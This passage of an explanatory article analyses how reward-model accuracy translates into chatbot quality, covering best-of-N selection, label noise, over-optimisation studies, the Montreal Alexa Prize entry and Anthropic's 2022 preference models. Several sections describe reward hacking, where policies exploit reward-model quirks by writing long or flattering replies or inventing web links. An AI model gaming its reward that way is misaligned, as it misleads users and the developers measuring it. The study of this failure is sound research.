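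The gain is in standard deviations of candidate quality, so it also depends on how much the candidates differ. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a paper on using a verifier to choose among candidate actions, makes this explicit. If quality has standard deviation $\sigma_G$ and the verifier adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma_V$, the gain is the expected maximum multiplied by

$$\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_V^2}}.$$

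When all the candidates are nearly the same, even a perfect reward model has little to choose between.

### Correcting for noisy labels

So far $A$ has meant agreement with true quality, but a test set measures agreement with labels, and some labels are wrong. Suppose that each label is right with probability $q$, independently of the pair and of the model's answer. The model then agrees with the label either when both are right or when both are wrong:

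$$A_{\text{measured}} = qA + (1-q)(1-A) = (1-q) + (2q-1)A$$

If each labeller is right with probability $q = 0.75$, two labellers agree 62.5% of the time, close to the 63% observed for Anthropic's dialogue data, and a perfect reward model would score only 75% against their labels. True accuracy is $A = (A_{\text{measured}} - 0.25)/0.5$, so a rise in measured accuracy from 60% to 62% corresponds to a rise in true accuracy from 70% to 74%.

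The correlation then rises from 0.59 to 0.68, and the best-of-16 gain from 1.04 to 1.21 standard deviations, an increase of about a sixth. The average chosen reply would beat 85% of the policy's ordinary replies before the improvement and 89% after it. To match this gain with the old reward model, the developer would have to generate about 31 candidates per reply instead of 16. Reddy M and Karmakar also give a shortcut for such comparisons, which implies 43 candidates here, but they warn that it is accurate only for very large N and overstates the number needed at practical sizes.

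The assumed value of $q$ affects the result less than one might expect:

| Share of labels that are right | Agreement between labellers | True accuracy | Correlation | Best-of-16 gain | Increase in gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 60% → 62% | 0.31 → 0.37 | 0.55 → 0.65 | 19% |
| 80% | 68% | 66.7% → 70% | 0.50 → 0.59 | 0.88 → 1.04 | 18% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 70% → 74% | 0.59 → 0.68 | 1.04 → 1.21 | 16% |
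| 70% | 58% | 75% → 80% | 0.71 → 0.81 | 1.25 → 1.43 | 14% |

If the labels are noisier, the same two-point measured gain is worth more in absolute terms. But the old model was also better than its measured accuracy suggested, so the proportional improvement is slightly smaller.

The correction also magnifies sampling error. With $q = 0.75$, it doubles every difference, so the earlier two-point lead with an interval from −0.8 to 4.8 becomes a four-point lead with an interval from −1.6 to 9.6. Noisy labels are a reason to think a real gain is larger than it appears, but they don't make the gain more likely to be real.

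A single value of $q$ is also a simplification. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses an equation of the same form to recover true preferences from noisy ratings of single replies, but estimates separate error rates for each reply. It notes that annotators seldom disagree when one reply ignores an explicit instruction, but often do when two reasonable replies make different trade-offs. Suppose annotators are always right on the clearer half of the pairs and guess on the rest. The labels are still right 75% of the time overall, and a measured accuracy of 60% still implies a true accuracy of 70%, but only on the clearer half. The guessed labels contain no information about the model's accuracy on the other pairs. The model probably does worse on those, in which case its true overall accuracy is below 70%.

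### Selection at every turn

A chatbot that uses best-of-16 chooses a reply at every turn, so the advantage can accumulate. Suppose a conversation's quality is the sum of the qualities of its replies, and the advantage is 0.17 standard deviations at each turn. Over ten turns, the total advantage is ten times as large. If the turns are independent, the standard deviation of the conversation's quality grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

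A reply chosen with the new reward model would be better than one chosen with the old model about 56% of the time for a single turn, and about 67% of the time for a ten-turn conversation. If users pick the better conversation only 75% of the time, they would prefer the new model's choice 53% of the time for a single turn and 59% for ten turns. A difference that is hard to detect in single replies could therefore show up in whole conversations.

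The effect is stronger if one poor reply can spoil a conversation. A reply counts as poor here if it is worse than the policy's average without selection. The chance that the chosen reply is poor falls from about 12% to 7%, and the share of ten-turn conversations with no poor reply rises from about 29% to 49%.

These figures rest on more assumptions than the single-turn calculation. As the conversation gets longer, the reward model has to stay equally accurate, including on histories that its own choices have produced, and the candidates have to stay equally varied. The best reply for the current turn also has to be good for the rest of the conversation, which is doubtful when the reward model is trained on last-turn comparisons. Such a model may reject a clarifying question at every opportunity, and losses would then accumulate instead of gains. The figures also assume that the turns are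 independent. If the model misjudges one user's tastes, it will probably misjudge them at all ten turns, and the variation will grow by more than a factor of $\sqrt{10}$.

### Systematic errors and easy test pairs

Reddy M and Karmakar tested the best-of-N formula outside the normal model and found that it could be wrong in either direction. In a task of finding short computer programs, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved only 0.32 of a perfect verifier's gain when choosing among 4,096 candidates. Some LLM judges with a correlation of only 0.12 achieved 0.74 of a perfect verifier's gain when choosing among 32, because they picked out the top candidates well even though their scores fitted quality poorly. A version of the formula that estimates the correlation from ranks was much more accurate, with a median error of about 4% on the LLM judges. This is mildly reassuring for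 the calculation above, which also starts from ranks. The scores don't have to follow a bell curve, as long as some stretching of the scale would make them jointly normal with quality.

Systematic errors are more troublesome than random ones. If a reward model's mistakes are unrelated from one reply to the next, reinforcement learning largely averages them out over many prompts. But if the reward model consistently overrates long or flattering replies, the policy can learn to write them. Of two reward models that are both 74% accurate, one with a fixed bias is therefore more dangerous to train against than one with scattered mistakes.

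The test pairs may also be easier than the comparisons the reward model makes in use. Benchmarks often pair replies from different chatbots, or a correct reply with a deliberately flawed one, while best-of-16 compares sixteen attempts by one policy. Suppose quality varies half as much among these attempts as among the test replies, and the noise in the scores is unchanged. The two models' accuracies of 70% and 74% then fall to about 61% and 64% on the policy's own candidates. In the original units, the benefit of the better model falls from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.07, a gain so small that a developer would have trouble noticing it.

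Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse which replies become more probable during reinforcement learning. They conclude that some mistakes are harmless, such as those about replies the policy almost never writes, and that others can help. If a mediocre reply starts out much more probable than the best one, training can stall around it for a long time, and a reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre reply a low score helps the policy move past it. The proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt, but the paper's experiments with real language models are consistent with them. A four-point gain in accuracy could therefore come from correcting harmful errors, harmless ones or even useful ones.

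### Over-optimisation

The hardest problem for the calculation is that selection changes which replies the reward model has to score. The highest-scoring replies include those that the model overrates, and their number grows as the developer optimises harder. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have been too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. In each of 100,000 pairs of replies, they labelled the one that this "gold" model scored higher as the preferred reply. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

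At first the gold score rose with the proxy's score. Later it levelled off and fell while the proxy's score continued to rise. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence from the starting policy, and found that two simple curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

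The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at the start, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. The team fitted the best-of-N curve to results up to N = 1,000, and the curve then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Quality on this curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a value of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so a better reward model can help by raising $\alpha$ or lowering $\beta$.

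The normal model corresponds to $\beta = 0$. Gao and colleagues show that if the score is quality plus independent normal noise, expected quality always rises with the score, but more slowly. For each point of score, it rises by $r^2$, which is 0.35 at 70% accuracy and 0.47 at 74%. Since this kind of noise can't make quality decline, they attribute the decline mostly to replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps.

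How much this matters depends on how hard the developer optimises. The KL divergence for best-of-N is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.8 for N = 16, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and about 10 for N = 60,000. Best-of-16 is mild optimisation, and the calculation is most trustworthy there. Reinforcement learning can go much further. In these experiments it also needed more divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so one can't use KL to compare the two methods. A KL penalty made training settle earlier but did not improve quality at a given divergence, although this result may depend on the experiments' settings.

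Larger proxies did better. Under reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ fitted all the proxy sizes and only $\beta$ changed, so a larger reward model reduced the later losses in quality without making quality rise faster at the start. More data also helped once there were at least about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, the proxies were barely better than chance. There was also weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs withstand optimisation equally well, however each reached that loss. If that held generally, a held-out test would be a good guide to a reward model's value.

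Wen and colleagues found exceptions when they trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the gold model, with the others as proxies. Pairs of proxy and gold models with similar accuracy behaved differently under best-of-N. Quality hardly fell with one gold model, but with another it fell for nearly every proxy. Experiments from 2024 to 2026 on whether accuracy predicts the quality of trained policies have also given mixed results.

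The 2022 study used GPT-3 models, noise-free labels and a gold model built in the same way as the proxies, so its numbers are out of date. The shape of its curves has held up better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4-judged win rates and found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that quality rises and then falls.

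In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied the effect of the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest quality a proxy could deliver grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. The same pattern appeared, with a slightly looser fit, when they drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which made 33.6% of the labels differ from the noiseless ones. In several settings, $\log M$ fitted almost as well.

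This growth is very slow. If the peak gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, a developer with 10,000 comparisons would need about 270,000 to raise the gain by a sixth. Even if a few points of accuracy are valuable, they may cost more than they are worth if the only way to get them is to collect more labels of the same kind.

Fresh labels on the current policy's replies are more useful. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model $k$ times during training would raise the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$ if the coefficients stay the same from round to round. Reddy M and Karmakar tried something similar in 2026 on a task where running the output gives its true reward. When they trained against a fixed reward model, the true reward fell by 90% while the reward model's score rose. When they refitted the reward model on a 10% stream of real outcomes, the final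 true reward was six times as high as with the fixed model, and higher than when an LLM judge supplied the same number of new labels. Conversations have no such automatic check, so the fresh labels would have to come from people.

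## The Montreal Alexa Prize chatbot, 2017: predicting a user's final rating

The easiest people to ask for labels are the users themselves. Developers of telephone systems were asking callers to rate whole dialogues long before RLHF, and in 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, turned such ratings into a formula. They assumed that satisfaction depends on whether callers got what they wanted and on what the dialogue cost them in turns, delays and corrections:

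$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

Here $\kappa$ is task success corrected for chance, each $c_i$ is a cost, and $\mathcal{N}$ rescales a quantity to mean zero and standard deviation one. The weights come from a linear regression on users' satisfaction ratings. Once developers have the weights, they can score new dialogues without asking users for ratings, which is also the purpose of a reward model. The paper illustrates the method with 16 made-up users. In that example, success gets a weight of 0.40 and corrections a weight of 0.78, and together they explain 92% of the variance in satisfaction. Walker and colleagues warned against applying the fitted weights to other systems or tasks.

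To compute $\kappa$, developers have to know what the caller wanted, and with real callers they usually don't. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, removed this requirement for a telephone service that recommended restaurants in Cambridge, England. Their policy earned 20 points for a successful dialogue and lost one point per turn. A classifier estimated the probability of success from the dialogue itself. After an initial period, the system asked users whether they had found everything they wanted only if that probability was between 15% and 85%. Otherwise, it relied on the classifier.

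In 454 of the 2,550 training dialogues, the system asked the user whether the dialogue had succeeded. Late in training, users reported success in 90.9% of dialogues, compared with 87.1% for a policy trained on every user's answer. Su and colleagues attributed the difference to careless answers, which their classifier treated as noise. The classifier was good enough to train this policy even though it was only modestly better than always predicting success. In the 2,096 dialogues where the system did not ask, the classifier agreed with the user about 95% of the time, a lead of five points, and it missed nearly half of the failures.

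Small talk is harder to score because there is no task to complete. The review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) concludes that PARADISE can't assess more sophisticated chatbots well because they are too complex, and that developers now use it much less.

### The reward model

In 2017 Amazon ran the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams built chatbots for spoken conversation on popular topics. Users could rate each conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes the University of Montreal's entry, in which 22 components, ranging from simple templates to neural networks, proposed replies. A selection policy scored these candidates and usually chose the one with the highest score, much as in best-of-N, except that the candidates came from different sources.

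The team first collected 199,678 ratings of single replies from crowd workers and trained the scoring network on 137,549 of them. Its scores correlated at 0.40 with the 38,831 ratings held out for testing. But the workers tended to overrate bland replies that fit almost anywhere, which are acceptable once but tiresome when repeated. The team lowered some of these ratings by hand. It still did not know whether the workers' ratings matched the ones users gave at the end of a conversation, so it built a reward model to predict the users' ratings directly.

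This reward model averaged five linear regressions, each with 23 inputs. Nine inputs described the candidate reply: its length, whether it consisted only of common function words, and the probability of each crowd rating according to the scoring network. The other 14 described the situation, including the type and sentiment of the user's last message, signs of confusion, and the number of turns so far. Each turn was a training example, with the user's final rating of the conversation as the target. The team used 3,255 rated dialogues for training and 1,085 for testing.

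On the test dialogues, the reward model's mean squared error was 0.96. Always predicting the average rating gave 0.99. The reward model therefore explained

$$1 - \frac{0.96}{0.99} \approx 0.03,$$

or about 3% of the variance in ratings. (Rounding in the published figures allows anything from 2% to 4%.) The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.19, against zero for the constant prediction. If predictions and satisfaction were jointly normal, either result would correspond to a pairwise accuracy of roughly 56%. Sampling error puts the 95% interval at about 54% to 58%, so the model had learned something, but not much.

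Even the 56% overstates how well the model can choose replies, because it applies to pairs of different conversations. The selection policy ranks replies within one conversation, where the 14 inputs about the situation are the same for every candidate. In a linear model, those inputs add the same amount to every score and cancel out, as the shared history does in a last-turn comparison, so only the nine inputs about the reply can affect the choice.

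Much of the model's accuracy may have come from inputs that cancel, such as the length of the conversation. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (Fang, 2019) reports a rank correlation of 0.16 between the number of turns and the user's rating in conversations with Sounding Board, the University of Washington chatbot that won the same competition. If length was nearly as informative in the Montreal data, a length-only baseline would have come close to the reward model's 0.19. People tend to stay longer in conversations they enjoy, but knowing that a conversation has already lasted 20 turns doesn't help to choose the next reply.

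### The live test

The Montreal team used the reward model in two ways. One was to fine-tune the scoring network to reproduce the reward model's predictions. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)*, by Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2018), reports that only the network's output layer changed.

The reward model's other use was in off-policy learning, which trains a policy on conversations recorded with earlier policies. The algorithm makes a reply more probable if it occurred in a highly rated conversation, and corrects for how likely the earlier policy was to choose it. In the basic version, each turn gets an equal share of the user's final rating, or zero if the user's next message is negative. The second version replaces that share with the reward model's prediction.

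Another policy learned from simulated conversations. The simulator predicted what kind of message the user would send next, choosing among 60 combinations of intention, sentiment and whether the message had any specific content. It then retrieved a recorded conversation that fitted the prediction, and the policy chose a reply. The reward was the crowd rating that the original scoring network predicted for this reply, so it didn't directly use users' final ratings. Serban and colleagues describe the choice between crowd ratings and final ratings as a trade-off between bias and variance, because crowd ratings are plentiful but don't measure satisfaction with a whole conversation, while final ratings measure it but are few and noisy.

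From 29 July to 6 August 2017, the team assigned users at random to one of six policies. It discarded ratings from returning users, which left about 200 ratings per policy. The average rating for all teams in the semi-finals was 2.92.

| Policy | Main training signal | Mean rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | None | 2.86 | 2.64 to 3.08 |
| Original scoring network | Crowd ratings of replies | 2.80 | 2.59 to 3.01 |
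| Fine-tuned scoring network | Reward model | 2.74 | 2.53 to 2.95 |
| Off-policy learner | Users' final ratings | 2.86 | 2.65 to 3.07 |
| Off-policy learner with learned reward | Reward model | 2.84 | 2.61 to 3.07 |
| Policy trained in simulation | Predicted crowd ratings | 3.15 | 2.95 to 3.35 |

Neither use of the reward model produced a visible gain. Fine-tuning on it lowered the mean rating by 0.06 (95% interval for the difference, about −0.36 to 0.24). Adding it to the off-policy learner lowered the mean by 0.02 (−0.33 to 0.29). These results rule out a large benefit but are compatible with a small benefit or a small harm. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 would have required roughly 3,500 users per policy.

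The policy trained in simulation beat the original scoring network by 0.35 points, with an interval of 0.06 to 0.64. It beat the hand-written rule and the basic off-policy learner by 0.29 points, but the interval for that difference reaches zero. Serban and colleagues report that it was significantly better than all the others, but they used a one-tailed test, which makes significance easier to reach. The best of six results is also more likely than the rest to have benefited from luck.

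Two further tests support this caution. With about 600 users per policy, the basic off-policy learner scored 3.06 and the simulation-trained policy 2.92. With about 300 per policy, the simulation-trained policy led by 3.06 to 3.03. *The Bottleneck Simulator* (2018), a later paper on the simulation method, reports all three tests, with about 3,000 users in total. Averaging the three differences, weighted by precision, puts the simulation-trained policy 0.01 points behind, with an interval of −0.14 to 0.11. Serban and colleagues suggest that the audience changed as the summer holidays ended and more users had tried rival chatbots. That may be true, but the combined results give no reason to prefer either policy. The later tests did not include the policies trained with the reward model.

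One result suggests that the reward model did harm. When the team ran the policies in its simulator, where each reply earns between −2 and 2, the original scoring network averaged −0.15 per reply and the fine-tuned one averaged −0.73. Choosing replies at random averaged −0.87. The comparison favours the original network because the simulator uses that network's predictions as rewards. Still, a drop almost to the random score suggests that fine-tuning erased most of what the network had learned about good replies.

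The likely reason is that the reward model's predictions barely varied. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, a model that explains 3% of their variance makes predictions with a standard deviation of about 0.17 points. Some of that variation comes from the situation rather than the reply, so a network can match the predictions closely and still rank the candidate replies badly. Training on last-turn comparisons would have avoided this problem.

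### Why the ratings were hard to predict

Serban and colleagues blame the small dataset first. Fang had 68,453 rated conversations and used about 41,000 of them for training, more than 12 times as many as in Montreal. Fang's best model had a rank correlation of 0.30 on the test conversations and explained 10% of the variance, which corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 60%. The comparison was not controlled, because the chatbot was different and Fang's best model used thousands of inputs computed from the complete conversation, including the user's words. A version with only 24 inputs, all describing how users reacted, reached a correlation of 0.24 on validation data. More data and better inputs probably both helped.

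The Montreal team also offers noisy ratings as an explanation. A single misunderstanding at the end could lead to a low rating for an otherwise good conversation. Ratings could also depend on the user's age, mood and expectations, on whether several people were talking to the device, and on speech recognition errors. The team found a correlation of only 0.05 to 0.09 between the recogniser's confidence and the rating, although most of the conversations it inspected contained several recognition errors.

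Noise in the ratings makes a reward model look worse than it is, but it can't explain all the weakness here. Even if half the variance in ratings had nothing to do with the conversation, the reward model's correlation with the other half would be $0.19/\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.27, and its pairwise accuracy would rise only to about 59%.

Users could stop the application without giving a score, and the team suspected that those who did were often dissatisfied or had wanted something else, such as a game. If so, the training data lacked many of the worst conversations. In Fang's collection, 57% of conversations with at least three user turns had no rating. Missing ratings can also distort a live test, because a policy's average is too high if some of the users it annoys leave without rating it.

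Finally, every turn in a conversation had the same target. If a user gave a 2 because of one absurd reply, the reward model learned to predict 2 for the sensible replies as well. Fang tested how well a conversation's rating reflects its parts by asking crowd workers which of two sections, each on a single topic, a user would have liked better. When the sections came from different conversations, the workers' choices had a correlation of only 0.05 with the users' overall ratings. The overall rating can't distinguish two sections of the same conversation, because they share it.

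A linear model trained on those overall ratings did better. When Fang applied it to sections of the same conversation, its scores had a correlation of 0.36 with the workers' choices. So a model trained on enough conversations can partly separate good sections from bad ones, but Montreal's 3,255 training dialogues were probably too few.

Labelling every turn removes the ambiguity but takes more work. In *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, Rojas-Barahona (2021) trained a model on 400 dialogues with a bus information service, using annotators' ratings of the interaction quality at each system turn. The model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 with those ratings. They were then used as the reward for training a policy with simulated users. On the harder version of the bus task, this policy had a task success rate of 97%, against 81% with the usual reward for completing the task.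 On the easier version, both rewards gave 99%. When the same model was used to train a policy for restaurant enquiries, success was 44%, against 99% with the usual reward. Other researchers have since tried to divide a session's score among its turns without labelling each one.

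## Anthropic's preference model, 2022: accuracy by data, model size and turn

Labelling every turn takes less extra work when the people chatting do it as they go. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, collected its early preference data this way. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports how accurate the resulting reward models were. The paper's language models are long out of date, but other researchers still train on the data.

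### Collecting the comparisons

At each turn, a crowdworker typed a message, chose between two replies and continued from the chosen one, so a typical conversation produced about four last-turn comparisons. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Helpfulness conversations therefore tended to improve as they went on, while harmlessness conversations got worse. Bai and colleagues later regretted having workers pick the more harmful reply, because beyond the first turn the data hardly showed what a good answer to a harmful request looks like.

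Roughly 20 workers accounted for about 80% of the data when the team vetted its workers. The team judged them on the quality of their conversations and did not check how often their choices agreed with anyone else's. It also discarded comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference, which makes the test sets somewhat easier.

The data came in three batches:

| Dataset | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
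|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A 52-billion-parameter model trained to behave as if it had read examples of a good assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model with best-of-N selection, usually N = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Policies trained with RLHF and replaced about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | None |

Most of the experiments use only the first two batches, which Bai and colleagues call the static dataset. They trained reward models in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. They first trained every model on comparisons built from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and then trained it on the human data for a single pass.

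### What more data and larger models bought

Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the amount of data, and also with the logarithm of model size. For the helpfulness data alone, the team fitted

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\,\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\,\log\frac{D}{8 \times 10^{4}},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. The paper does not give the base of the logarithm here, but elsewhere it puts log 64 at about 4.2, which is the natural logarithm. On that reading, doubling the data adds 1.0 percentage point of accuracy and doubling the model adds 0.5.

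With 80,000 comparisons, the formula gives an accuracy of about 65.7% for the smallest model and 71.5% for the largest, a gain of less than six points for a model 4,000 times as large. A two-point gain, as in the worked calculation, would take nearly four times the data or about 17 times the parameters.

The formula is only a rough guide. Its data term is based on how accuracy rose during single training runs, which takes less compute than training a separate model for each amount of data but may give a different slope. Accuracy also rose less regularly when the team mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data.

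Larger models also handled a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data better. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, presumably because a refusal often wins a harmlessness comparison and loses a helpfulness one. When the team raised the weight on harmlessness examples from 1 to 10, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% for the smallest model and only 1.5% for the largest. Measuring accuracy only on helpfulness data would miss this advantage.

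### Later turns and better replies

Reward models were slightly more accurate on the first exchange of a conversation than on later ones, where accuracy was nearly constant. This supports one assumption behind the calculation for ten-turn conversations, that the reward model is about as accurate on late replies as on early ones. But every comparison was between two final replies, so the result doesn't show that the model could identify the better of two whole conversations.

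Accuracy depended more on the quality of the replies than on the turn. When Bai and colleagues kept only pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They suggest that telling good replies apart may take more skill, that the training data contained few very good replies, and that two high-scoring replies are bound to have similar scores.

The final reward model, trained on all three batches, was right on 74% of held-out pairs from the base data, 70% from the rejection-sampling data and 67% from the online data. Its accuracy fell by seven points as the chatbots writing the replies improved. A reward model's accuracy therefore depends on which chatbot wrote the replies, and replies become harder to judge as the policy improves.

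The team collected online data for this reason. To test whether it helped, they trained two reward models on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each, one using only base data and the other using about 15,000 comparisons from each batch. They then trained a policy against each reward model with the same settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the mixed-data model. The test covered only one pair of training runs, but both reward models used the same amount of data, so the most likely explanation is that comparisons between better replies were more useful.

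### An independent test, and agreement with researchers

High accuracy on crowdworkers' choices could mean only that a reward model has learned the workers' habits. As an independent check, Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on comparisons that Anthropic had built earlier to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and it got 86% right. They cite another group's finding that people averaged 75% on the same test.

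The model was confidently wrong on three pairs, and all three errors concerned honesty. In the worst case, a user asks how American presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant admits it doesn't know and suggests a web search. In the other, it gives a fluent explanation with false numbers, including 270 electors in total and a winning threshold of 250. The reward model strongly favoured the false explanation. Anthropic's researchers had written that reply, while the training data contained only replies written by language models, so the model had not learned from any examples like it.

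The crowdworkers' labels may also have contributed. The team told the workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts. It found that they often preferred replies with web links that did not work. A reward model can learn that preference, and a policy trained on its scores can then learn to invent links.

Anthropic's researchers also labelled about 320 of the test pairs and agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of them (95% interval roughly 58% to 68%). The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This is plausible if each worker's choices combine widely shared preferences with individual slips, because a model trained on many choices learns mainly the shared preferences.

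But random slips can't explain all the disagreement. If they did, a perfect reward model would match about 75% of the workers' labels, as in the worked calculation, and the model that reached 74% on the base data would be almost perfect, which is hard to believe given the election example.

There are two likely explanations. The 320 pairs may have been unusually difficult, since the reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set, and the team suspected that the sample was poor. The workers may also have shared habits that the researchers did not, such as the liking for links. A model that learns these habits predicts the workers' labels more accurately without getting better at judging replies.

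### From score differences to win rates

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the size of a score difference predicted how often people preferred the higher-scoring reply. They grouped held-out pairs by score difference and compared the reward model's accuracy in each group with the Bradley–Terry prediction, $\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference. To have enough pairs, they held out 35% of the static data for this test instead of the usual 5%. The model trained only on helpfulness was very well calibrated. The one trained on both kinds of data was slightly underconfident, meaning that people preferred the higher-scoring reply a little more often than predicted.

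When the scores are calibrated, developers can convert them into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. Under Elo, a player who leads by $E$ points wins with probability $1/(1 + 10^{-E/400})$. This equals $\sigma(\Delta)$ when $10^{E/400} = e^{\Delta}$, so

$$E = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\Delta \approx 174\,\Delta.$$

| Score difference | Elo difference | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 | 52.5% |
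| 0.5 | 87 | 62% |
| 1 | 174 | 73% |
| 2 | 347 | 88% |
| 4 | 695 | 98% |

A win rate can also be converted into a score difference. Crowdworkers preferred replies from Anthropic's final helpful and harmless policy to replies from hired professional writers about 57% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.28, or 49 Elo points.

In principle, a developer could therefore use a policy's average score to predict how much people would prefer it to the starting policy. Bai and colleagues tested this by having crowdworkers chat with versions of the policy saved at different points in training. The policy improved, but by significantly less than the reward model predicted.

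Much of the shortfall came from differences in the conversations. During training, the reward model scored one new reply at the end of a conversation that other models had already written. In the live test, the two policies being compared wrote all of the assistant's turns, so their replies had different histories. When the team applied the reward model to the live conversations, its predictions were considerably closer to the crowdworkers' judgments. Measuring progress only on single replies to old conversations can therefore overestimate the improvement in new ones.

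Adding up score differences may also have exaggerated the improvement. If policy A scores two points above B, and B two points above C, the model predicts that A will beat C 98% of the time. That prediction could be too high even if each two-point difference is well calibrated. The remaining possible explanation is over-optimisation. The team recalculated the Elo ratings using only which reply the reward model ranked higher, and this made little difference, so the model was apparently ranking some replies wrongly as well as exaggerating the gaps between them.

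### Checking one reward model with another

Live tests are slow and expensive, so the team also looked for over-optimisation without collecting new labels. It split the static dataset into two halves of about 70,000 comparisons each and trained a reward model on each half. It then trained a policy against one reward model and scored the policy's replies with the other. Both scores should have risen if the policy had really improved, but only the first model's score should have risen if the policy had learned to exploit that model's quirks.

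With reward models of 52 billion parameters, the two scores rose together until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model used in training gave the policy a higher average score than the model used for checking. Early in training, both scores rose roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, which matches the initial part of the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted later that year.

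Over-optimisation may have begun before 150,000 samples. Bai and colleagues point out that the two reward models could share weaknesses. Both models learned from the same pool of workers, so if one overrated replies with dead links, the other probably did too. The exact number also depends on the settings, which included a limit of 32 tokens per reply and a very weak KL penalty.

The team repeated the experiment with other sizes of policy and reward model. Larger reward models allowed more training before quality suffered. When small policies trained against reward models of their own size, the 52-billion-parameter model eventually gave them poor scores. A larger reward model could therefore be worth more than its few extra points of accuracy suggest.

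### How other reward models compared

Other developers published results for similar reward models between 2020 and 2023. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had people compare summaries of the same text. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), covered a much wider range of requests, and Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) covered conversations averaging about four turns.

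| Work | Accuracy on held-out human labels | Gain from doubling the data | Gain from doubling the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 62.3% to 70.8%, depending on which policies wrote the summaries | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | 67% to 74%, depending on the batch | 1.0 point | 0.5 points |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 72.4% | No figure | Only one size used, 6 billion parameters |
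| Llama 2, 2023 | 63.2% for helpfulness, 64.5% for safety | Still rising | Still rising |

Doubling the data improved accuracy more than doubling the model's size for Anthropic's conversations, but less for summaries. Method alone does not seem to explain the difference. When Bai and colleagues trained their own reward models on the summary data, accuracy changed abruptly somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters and did not follow a simple formula. They suggest this may be because a 6-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries. A developer choosing between more labels and a larger model can't safely rely on results from another dataset. The team behind the Chinese chatbot ChatGLM, for instance, reported in *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) that increasing the model from 6 to 32 billion parameters brought only a marginal gain, at an accuracy of about 65%.

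The accuracies in the table can't be used to rank the reward models, because the test sets differ. Meta's helpfulness model scored 63.2% on Meta's own test and 72.0% on Anthropic's. Meta's test includes pairs that annotators marked as "negligibly better" or unsure, and the model was right on only 54.7% of these, compared with 80.7% of pairs marked "significantly better". Meta argued that accuracy on the clear pairs matters most for improving a chatbot.

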